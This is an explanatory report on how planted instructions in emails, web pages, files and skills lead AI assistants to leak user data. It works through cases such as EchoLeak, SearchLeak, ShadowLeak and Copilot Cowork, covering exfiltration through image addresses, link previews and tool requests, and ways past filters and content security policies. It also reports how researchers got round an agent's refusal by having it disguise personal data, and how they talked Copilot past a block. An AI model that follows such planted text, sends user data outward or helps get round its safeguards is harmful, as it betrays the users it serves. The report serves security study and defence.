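# How untrusted images, documents and web pages make AI assistants leak their users' data

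## How can content an assistant reads make it leak its user's data?

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The first chatbots of this kind worked only from what the user typed. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can now also search a mailbox, open shared files, browse the web and send messages, which accounts for much of their usefulness at work. These abilities also expose them to untrusted content, meaning any text, image, file or web page that an outsider can write or alter. Anyone can send an email or publish a page, so anyone can write text that somebody else's assistant may read.

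The content an assistant reads sometimes contains instructions. A stranger's email might tell the assistant to look up something private and pass it on, and the assistant may act as if its user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they call sending private data to someone who should not have it exfiltration. This can happen without any carelessness by the user, who may only have asked for a summary of the morning's mail.

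### One stream of text

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Before each answer, software assembles this sequence, called the model's context, from the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and any messages, files or pages the request calls for. The context also includes the results of earlier tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model that software carries out, such as fetching a page or sending a message. Microsoft's account of how it defends its products gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page. The software adds the page's text to the request and gives the model the combined text. A sentence on the page that reads like an instruction therefore reaches the model in the same form as the user's request.

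Older software had a similar flaw. Many databases take their commands in a language called SQL, and early web programmers built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could change the command, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database can only treat that text as a value. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material.

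The fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous for this reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and has met many web security specialists who assume the two problems are alike. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so it does not handle commands and values differently as a database engine does. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

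Developers put role tags around each stretch of text in the context to label it as the user's, the assistant's own or the output of a tool. They train the model to use tool output as information without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how the model represents the text internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the probes still scored those messages as 76 to 88 percent user text and never more than 20 percent tool output, so the style of the text had affected the scores more than its label did.

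The same probes predicted leaks. Ye and colleagues planted a command to upload a private file in web pages, then had an agent (an assistant that carries out a series of actions by itself) summarise the pages. They kept the command fixed and varied the framing around it over 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command scored lowest as user text to 70 percent where it scored highest. A framing that raised the score might also have affected the model in some other way, but the relation between score and success held after they controlled for the role that each framing claimed. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and how far the finding extends to larger ones is not yet known.

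Could better training bring the error down to zero? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, for any model that processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal machinery. Suppose an ideal observer looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source or an untrusted one, the two being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

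½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they have no overlap. With a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses. At the input some overlap is certain, since the word "send" gets the same numerical code in a user's request and in a stranger's email. For the deeper layers, where the decision to make a tool call takes shape, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it. That weakens the claim of impossibility, although the measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption look reasonable for the models they probed. Nor does the formula put a floor under the error, so training may make it very small. The theorem also leaves out systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call goes ahead, and this exception matters a good deal: a defence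 of that kind can work even when the model has been fooled.

### When the attacker is not the user

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone else plants instructions where the model will later retrieve them, or emails them to the victim. They showed this working against Bing Chat, which ran on the model GPT-4, and against their own test applications. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and text on that page could steer it even when the text was invisible to human visitors. The paper compares letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code. It also warns that if a personal assistant can read and send email and has access to personal data, a planted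 message might make it leak that data with no human involved.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The message looked like routine office correspondence, and in testing the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Criminals have also started to use this kind of attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions.

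Leaks caused by content an assistant reads are different from jailbreaks, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into producing material that its maker has forbidden. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling jailbreaks prompt injection. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classifies an attack as direct if the attacker is the system's primary user and indirect if the attacker is a third party, in which case the primary user is in many cases the victim. The difference affects the defence. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the steps of a leak, such as finding a message, opening a page and showing a picture, are seldom harmful in themselves, and users routinely ask for them. They become harmful because a stranger asked for them, and the model cannot reliably tell where a request came from.

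### Three conditions for a leak

Willison reduced the problem to a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three is vulnerable to data theft. The list is useful partly because it leaves out the quality of the model, so someone who knows which tools and data an assistant has can check for all three without running any tests.

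In the mail summary example, an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a letter from the personnel department about the worker's salary. Another, from a stranger, contains instructions to find the salary and pass it on. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through a very similar case with an imagined "Email-Bot", and shows that a designer can stop the leak by breaking any of the three links in the chain.

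If the assistant reads mail only from approved senders, the stranger's message never enters its context. If it has no access to private data, for example because it runs on a test mailbox, it may follow the planted instructions but will find no salary letter. If it cannot send data to outsiders, it may still follow the instructions, find the letter and copy the salary into the summary, but the summary goes only to the worker, who already knows the salary.

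Each of these repairs has a drawback. A mail assistant that ignores messages from strangers is little help with a busy inbox, and one without access to private data cannot summarise the inbox at all, so blocking the outward route is the natural choice for this product. Meta's rule lets an agent have any two of the three properties within one session. If an agent needs all three, the rule requires human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta also widened the third property to include changes of state, since a planted instruction can do harm without leaking anything. The company concedes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it.

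David C repeats a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The office worker would not let a stranger search the mailbox. Likewise, the assistant could summarise a stranger's message but not look anything else up while that message was in its context.

Deciding what counts as untrusted is harder than the example suggests. A trusted colleague may forward a stranger's text, and a list of approved senders will let it through. Taint tracking tries to deal with this by labelling the text itself with its origin. Some attacks also work without any instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that even if an agent ignores every outside command, false data can still spoil its work through the arguments of its tool calls. For example, an assistant following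 only its user's instructions could copy a false contact address out of a document and send a confidential reply there.

### How the data gets out

A mail summariser that cannot send mail often still meets the third condition, because a web address can carry a message. When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's address to the server, and servers commonly log these requests, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The first part of an address identifies the server. The rest specifies which item to return, but whoever composes the address can write almost anything there. If it includes a salary, the server's owner can read the salary in the log, whether or not the requested item exists.

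Browsers make many such requests without a click. A web page usually contains only the addresses of its pictures, and the browser fetches each picture as it lays out the page. Many chat assistants display their answers in the same way. The model writes in Markdown, a plain-text notation for links, images and formatting, and the chat program renders this, turning it into a displayed page. If planted instructions lead the model to include an image whose address contains private data, the user's browser sends the data to that address as soon as the answer appears. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on such an image request.

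Microsoft lists four routes by which data can leak, the first being images. The second is clickable links, which work the same way but need the user to click. The third is tool calls. An assistant that can write to a public code repository, for example, can publish private data there without anything appearing in the chat window. The fourth, covert channels, covers tool calls that carry no private text but have an effect an outsider can observe. Whether the assistant makes the call conveys one bit. This is slow, but a six-digit login code is only about twenty bits.

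Different software controls these routes. The program that renders the answer can block outside images, but that doesn't stop a tool from posting to a public site. A covert channel can get past even a filter that checks every outgoing message for private data, because the messages contain none.

### Defences that usually work and defences that always do

Microsoft sorts its protections into two kinds. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Examples include telling the model to ignore any instructions it finds in documents and using a classifier to scan incoming text for planted commands. Deterministic defences block a given kind of leak every time, whatever the model does. For example, a chat program that never loads images from outside servers can't leak data through image requests.

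The distinction matters more because attackers can try repeatedly, and another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that stops 95 percent of attacks leaves p at 0.05, which gives the attacker a better than even chance by the fourteenth message and a more than 99 percent chance after a hundred. If the filter stops 99 percent, the attacker still has a better than even chance by the sixty-ninth message. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of commercial products that advertise figures like 95 percent, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

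Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances. A filter that catches one message will probably catch an exact copy, so resending the same message helps less than the formula predicts. An attacker who rewords the message each time may do better than the formula predicts, and David C notes that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack to avoid a list of forbidden phrases. But attackers will probably need several tries to get a message right, and a defender who logs failed tool calls may notice them. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If a message that works once in a hundred times were sent to ten thousand users of the same assistant, it would produce about a hundred leaks, and each user would have received only one suspicious email.

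Probabilistic defences are still worth having. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, it has added a check on outgoing requests that either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Microsoft likewise designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed.

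A deterministic defence guarantees protection only in the cases its designers thought to cover. Nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect the injection itself, which Microsoft describes as an open research problem. Willison lists leaks from more than a dozen products between 2023 and 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. Such a fix doesn't make the model less likely to follow planted text, and any route the vendor overlooked stays open.

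## How does displaying an answer send private data out?

Vendors began to close the image route in 2023, one product at a time, after outside researchers had shown that it worked. In late March, Roman Samoilenko noticed that ChatGPT would display a Markdown image from an outside server, and that the image's address could contain text from the conversation. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to the finding on 14 April. Samoilenko used a single-pixel image, which a user would hardly notice. Getting the instructions into the chat was less certain, because a visitor had to copy text from a web page that added the instructions to it, then paste that text into ChatGPT.

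Plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages, video transcripts and other outside material, soon made the pasting unnecessary. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, independently found the image flaw in early April. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* shows how a web page's author could take over a session once a plugin retrieved the page. In his demonstration, ChatGPT summarised the earlier conversation, put the summary into an image address and displayed the image, which sent the text to Rehberger's server.

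Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. The company replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records this decision as "won't fix". OpenAI was right in the narrow sense that the model, the Markdown display and the browser each worked as designed, but combining them caused the leak.

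Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the user's open web page without a plugin, had the same flaw. Rehberger reported it on 8 April 2023. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* shows that a comment or an advertisement on a page was enough to send out other data from the same page. In the demonstration, the planted text took effect at once, but the image appeared only a couple of exchanges later. Rehberger built in the delay to show how completely an outsider could control the assistant.

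Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. His old tests no longer worked, apparently in part because the Bing Chat page now had a content security policy (CSP), which tells the browser which servers it may load content from. The model could still write an image address containing a secret, but the browser would not send a request to a server that the policy did not list. The policy listed four entries for images, all Bing's own servers, because Bing Chat still had to show users the pictures it made for them.

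Sources differ on the date of this fix. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, which Rehberger wrote almost three years later, dates Microsoft's policy to May 2023. The June date is probably more reliable because it comes from a post with a dated timeline, written soon after the events. Microsoft may also have switched the policy on some weeks before it told Rehberger.

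OpenAI changed its mind in December 2023, more than eight months after the report, and introduced a fix described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, and left the image out if the server judged the address unsafe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, found this "a bit weird", since OpenAI could simply have blocked every image from an outside domain.

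Anyone can read a page's content security policy, but OpenAI did not publish its rule for deciding which addresses were safe. Rehberger could not work out why the check passed some addresses on his test server and rejected similar ones. The check passed enough addresses to leak data a few characters at a time. The repair was therefore only partial, although such a leak is slow and OpenAI could have noticed it in its logs.

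The larger gap was that OpenAI had built the check into the web page, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own copy, and the iPhone app did not have one. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, reports that the Mac app, released in 2024, lacked it too. By then ChatGPT had a long-term memory that carried information about the user from one conversation to the next, and Rehberger found that a website, document or image could plant instructions in it. In an app without the check, instructions planted once would make ChatGPT send out every later conversation. A check on OpenAI's servers would have covered all the apps. Rehberger suspects that the company avoided this so that answers could appear while the model was still writing them.

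Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported the same image flaw, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and NotebookLM, Discord and GitHub Copilot Chat. OpenAI has since rebuilt its address check, but ChatGPT still shows outside images in some cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti of Permiso Security found that ChatGPT's display automatically loads images whose addresses come from a web page it has just summarised. Ahmeti was concerned about phishing, because users trust the display in which these images and links appear. An address that the attacker wrote in advance cannot contain anything from the conversation, but the attacker can learn from the request that somebody has had the page summarised.

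### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's own material. When an employee asks something, software searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can email employees who do, and the search may pick up those emails. By 2025 Microsoft had added several defences to stop such an email from making Copilot display an image from an outside server.

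Rehberger reports that in February 2024 a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a clickable link in invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, worked without a click. The security company Aim Security found the vulnerability in January 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the victim only had to use the assistant as usual. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said that Copilot scans mail in the background, according to Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The researchers' own, more detailed account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First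 Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. It explains that the planted email has no effect until the employee asks a question that makes Copilot's search retrieve it, and that the researchers wrote the email so that questions on various workplace topics would retrieve it.

Whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind depends on the definition. Rehberger now calls the 2023 ChatGPT flaw zero-click as well, since the image loaded by itself. Ravia argues that in earlier attacks the victim had pointed the chatbot at the hostile material, or the attacker could get only narrow kinds of data. An EchoLeak attacker could email a stranger, wait, and get anything in Copilot's context: the chat so far, the files and messages retrieved for it, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

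The email first had to get past the classifier that Microsoft used to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. The classifier missed it because the text read as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Many ordinary work emails ask someone to find information and put it somewhere, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one would presumably block many of those too. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

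Microsoft's next defence was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them, and did the same with outside images. Markdown has several ways of writing the same link, and the filter missed some that the program displaying the answer recognised. A link written in one of those forms passed through the filter as plain text and appeared on the screen as a working link. Images got through in the same way. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents, recommends permitting a short list of forms and dropping everything else, so that the filter no longer has to anticipate every way of writing a link.

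An image that survived the filter still had to load, and Copilot's content security policy at first prevented this. The browser refused to contact the researchers' server because it was not on the policy's list of permitted servers. But the list had several dozen entries, and some of the servers on it would fetch a page from another address on request. If the image address pointed to one of these servers and included the attacker's address as the page to fetch, the browser contacted only the permitted server, which then passed the private data to the attacker's server in a second request. The policy didn't block that request because a browser applies the policy only to requests it makes itself.

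Web developers have known this type of flaw for years as server-side request forgery. Aim's researchers first found a service that would work only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found another, belonging to Teams, that required no action from the victim.

Copilot normally names the messages it has drawn on, which might have exposed the attack, but the planted email also kept Copilot from naming it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

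Once Aim's researchers had found gaps in the link filter and the list of permitted servers, only the classifier could still stop the email from leaking data. A link filter that misses one form of link misses it every time, and a permitted server that fetches outside pages does so for anyone who requests them. Security engineers often estimate the strength of layered defences by multiplying their failure rates. If three independent filters each stopped 95 percent of attacks, only one attack in 8,000 would get past all three. That calculation may suit a classifier, whose mistakes vary with the wording of each message, but it doesn't suit the other two defences, because an attacker who finds a gap in them can use it every time.

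Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it in January 2025. Goldman reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customer had been affected. Aim held back its findings until the repair was complete, and they became public on 11 June with Microsoft's advisory. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this sort. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

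Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's changes after EchoLeak included removing embedded images and the previously missed forms of link from incoming outside mail. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside mail out of Copilot's context in some situations, though users then lose some relevant answers. Reddy and Gujral did not test the repaired product, so their account does not show how complete the repair was.

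Ravia would instead draw the line where text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. He calls EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation" for this reason. On this view, the warning sign was that an outsider's email referred to material beyond the email itself, however innocent its wording. Aim developed a guardrail on this principle, so it has an interest in the diagnosis being accepted. But the diagnosis does cover an earlier stage of the leak, while the link filter and the security policy dealt only with the last.

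### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another leak through an image in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three weaknesses, each of which would have been manageable alone. Microsoft had given the chain the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

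The hostile input arrived in a link that the victim clicked. Copilot's search page accepts a question as part of its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated any text in that part of the address as instructions and carried them out without waiting for the user to type or confirm anything. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that judge links by their destination would not normally block it.

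EchoLeak's instructions came in an email that Copilot retrieved, and a system can at least label such text as coming from outside. SearchLeak's instructions took the place of the user's own request, and the software presented them to the model as the user's words. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would therefore have followed them. One defence would have been for the page to fill in the search and wait for the user to press a button, which would have given the victim a chance to read it first.

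After Copilot searched the mailbox, its answer contained an image whose address included what it had found. To guard against dangerous markup (the code that tells a browser to show images and other elements), Microsoft wrapped the finished answer in a block that browsers display as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear on the screen while the model is still writing them, and this safeguard ran only after the model had finished. By then, the browser had already treated the unfinished answer as part of an ordinary page and requested the image, which sent out the data in its address.

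Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. Varonis recommends cleaning the answer as it is displayed instead of afterwards. This can be harder than cleaning a finished answer, because a piece of text may end halfway through an image's address and look harmless until the rest arrives.

Copilot's content security policy should still have blocked the request, but it allowed connections to Bing's servers, as Bing Chat's policy had in 2023. One of Bing's services fetches images from addresses that users supply so that it can analyse them. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the server that Varonis had set up to act as the attacker's. Aim had reported the same type of gap in a different Microsoft service a year earlier.

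Both services belonged to Microsoft, so permitting only the company's own servers would not have helped. A safe list also has to account for what each server will do on request. Varonis advises treating any permitted server that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for data to leave. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* covers leaks from Superhuman and Salesforce, which made different mistakes with their lists.

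Varonis's demonstration sent out the title of an email. Email titles often contain login security codes, which can stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web. Copilot could also reach calendar entries, meeting notes and any indexed file that the user had permission to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Because the chain needed all three weaknesses, Microsoft could have broken it by repairing any one of them. The same was true of EchoLeak. But attackers could still use the unrepaired weaknesses in another chain. Varonis had already used SearchLeak's method of entry in Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The enterprise version turned out to accept the same kind of link.

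Varonis later found another one-click leak in Copilot Personal, which it named CoSnitch. It exposed data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and Microsoft has since patched it. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the researchers found the leak by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, until its explanations gave them a way around the block. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reported three more attacks, which resemble one another and are together called ReLeak.

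### Link previews and messages to oneself

Microsoft controls the page that displays Copilot's answers, so it can at least restrict what that page loads. Many assistants instead answer inside Slack, Teams, Telegram or Discord, where another company's program displays the answer. These programs usually show a preview of any link in a message, with the linked page's title, a picture and a short description. The program has to fetch the page to build the preview, so any private data in the link leaks as soon as the message arrives, even if nobody clicks the link.

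Rehberger described this risk in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, 2024). Slack previews links by default, including those in messages that apps post. In Rehberger's test, the request came from Slack's own link-fetching program, so a content security policy in the user's browser would not have blocked it. Slack also previewed an address posted as plain text, so removing link formatting would not have helped either. Amazon had fixed a leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links, but that works only where the vendor also controls the display. In Slack, an assistant's developer can instead turn off previews in each message the assistant posts.

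PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* covers a wider range of products. PromptArmor, a security company, set up a website that recorded link preview requests and invited people to test their own combinations of assistant and messaging app. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people operate through such apps, leaked data by default on Telegram. Switching off previews stopped the site from receiving the data. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* names Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the affected platforms. Because participants chose what to test, the results identify combinations that can leak but don't show how common they are.

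In these cases the missing control was a setting to turn off link previews, which neither the messaging company nor the assistant's developer had reason to think was its responsibility. Messaging apps introduced previews for links that people chose to share. The developer might reasonably have thought a link fairly safe because the user would have to click it, but previews remove that protection. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers turn previews off for particular chats or channels, and wants developers to use the settings that already exist.

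An assistant can also leak data through a message to its own user. Copilot Cowork, an agent in Microsoft 365, works with the user's permissions and can send emails and Teams messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sending them. However, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison discussed on 26 May 2026, found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user, and that the user had no setting to change this.

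The mail assistant in the earlier salary example was safe because its summary went only to the worker. Sending a message only to the user does not give Cowork the same protection, because Outlook and Teams can load outside images when the user opens a message. An image address in Cowork's message could therefore send data to an attacker as soon as the user read it. The approval rule depended on who would receive the message, not on what the program displaying it would do.

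An image address has room for only a short piece of text, but the attack obtained whole files. Cowork can get download links that already include permission to open a file, so anyone with the link can download it. The planted instructions made Cowork put these links into the image addresses. The user could not have caught this by checking Cowork's record of its actions, because the record did not show the content of the message.

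In PromptArmor's test, the hostile instructions were in a skill, a file that tells the agent how to do a particular job. People often download such files from the internet. The instructions took up five of the file's 81 lines and took effect when the user asked for a review of the week's work. The attack succeeded in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that works only 55 percent of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty. A skill also favours the attacker, because the user installs it so that the agent will follow it. PromptArmor says the attack does not depend on where the instructions come from, but these trials don't show how often it would succeed with instructions in an ordinary email.

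Using a stronger model did not prevent the leak. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the attack with only Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them. If a user schedules a task such as the weekly review to run automatically, the agent may prepare a new leak each week with nobody watching.

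PromptArmor reported the case as a risk in the product's design and mentioned no fix from Microsoft. It advised administrators to reduce each user's access, and so the agent's, and to block downloads of sensitive files, which also blocks the download links. People can then view those files only in a browser and cannot print them, sync them or open them in Word or Excel.

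## How do tool calls and browsing leak data without anything on screen?

The Copilot Cowork attack worked only when Outlook or Teams loaded an image. An assistant with a tool for opening web pages can leak data without that step, because when it opens a page, any private data in the address reaches whoever runs the server. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calls the change from chat models to agents with tools a discontinuity in security. A model in an ordinary chat program can normally disclose data only in the text it writes, while an agent with tools can choose an outside destination and act there on its user's behalf.

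Content security policies have no effect on a request made by a tool, because the user's browser isn't involved. Cleaning up the answer comes too late, because the tool runs while the model is still working, and the finished answer may contain nothing unusual.

Who can notice the request depends on where the tool runs. Many coding assistants run on the programmer's computer, so their requests usually pass through the employer's network, where a log may record them. Other tools run on the vendor's servers, so the request goes straight from there to the attacker, and the employer's logs show only an employee using an approved assistant. If the assistant reads email, the mail provider may have a record of which messages it opened, but that record wouldn't reveal the leak, because the assistant would have opened the same messages to do what the user asked.

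### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, is a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services, so it can read private mail and public web pages in one task. Radware, a security company, describes in *ShadowLeak* how its researchers used that combination to take personal data out of a mailbox.

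The test mailbox held an email from a personnel department with an employee's name and home address. The researchers sent a second email that looked like routine correspondence about a restructuring. It contained instructions, which formatting could hide from a human reader, to find the name and home address and open a URL that included them, on a server the researchers controlled. The attack started when the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent then read both emails and opened the URL without asking the user or displaying anything.

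Getting the attack to work took several rounds. A plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address failed, and so did a version that presented the transfer as something the user wanted. Radware later found it fairly easy to get the model to treat the task as legitimate, but much harder to get the request out. The agent flagged the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. Deep Research displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the researchers see where each attempt had failed. Some later attempts reached their server, but the requests contained no personal data.

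The last obstacle was that the agent would not put readable personal details into a web address. The researchers got past it by having the model disguise the details first, supposedly to protect them, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Any check that searches outgoing requests for names and addresses has this weakness, because a model can rewrite the same information in many ways before the check runs.

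The final version of Radware's attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran, so the true success rate may be lower. OpenAI later described an email attack from 2025 that worked half the time in testing, which seems to be the same attack or a closely related one. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version one day after its first report, which may explain the different figures.

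Radware emphasizes most that OpenAI's browsing tool sent the request from OpenAI's own cloud, so the victim's employer could not have caught it with a web gateway, monitoring software on the employee's computer or a browser policy. OpenAI was already checking image addresses before the ChatGPT web page displayed the images, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent opened by itself, so the data could go to any server.

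Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed, so it is unclear whether the company restricted the tool or made the model less likely to follow malicious instructions, which would reduce the chance of a leak but not rule one out.

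Radware suggests that companies using such agents strip hidden text from emails before the agent reads them, though it expects this to help only a little. It prefers software that continuously compares the agent's actions with the user's original goal, and it was recruiting customers to try its own product for protecting agents. Radware also expects the attack to work on other services that Deep Research can read, such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub, but it demonstrated the leak only with Gmail.

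### Four more leaks through tools

Researchers have since found similar leaks in products for programmers and office staff. In *AgentFlayer*, the security research group Zenity Labs connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work as "tickets". PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* tests Google's code editor, whose agent runs on the company's Gemini model. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* covers Atlassian's own assistant, which works across Jira and the document system Confluence. The most recent case, SalesBleed, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for running agents over customer records. Zenity Labs disclosed it on 24 September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*).

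| Case | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | Vendor's response at the latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, mid-2025 | Email | Gmail messages | Web page request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed in August 2025 |
| Cursor with Jira, August 2025 | Support email that became a ticket | Secrets in the code and elsewhere on the computer | Web request or ticket comment | "Known issue"; advice to users, no fix reported |
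| Antigravity, November 2025 | Guide on a web page | Credentials and code | Web page request from the agent's browser | Known issue; Google was working on a fix |
| Rovo, 2026 | Uploaded file | Jira tickets and Confluence documents | Web page request from Rovo's page-opening tool | No fix reported by 8 August 2026 |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Form on a public website | Customer records | Image address or Slack link preview | Fixed by 21 September 2026 |

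The attackers in the Antigravity and Rovo cases had to wait for a user to give the agent their text. The Antigravity user gave it a link to a guide for connecting Oracle software, and the Rovo user uploaded a document about organising tickets. With Cursor and Agentforce, the attacker could put text into the company's own systems. Many companies automatically copy messages from a support mailbox into Jira, so a stranger's email becomes an internal ticket. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature copies whatever a visitor types into a public form into the customer database. By the time an employee asks an agent to handle the ticket or sales enquiry, it looks like any other company record. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, adds that a planted record could sit in Salesforce unnoticed for a long time, and that every new request about it gave the instructions another chance to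 work.

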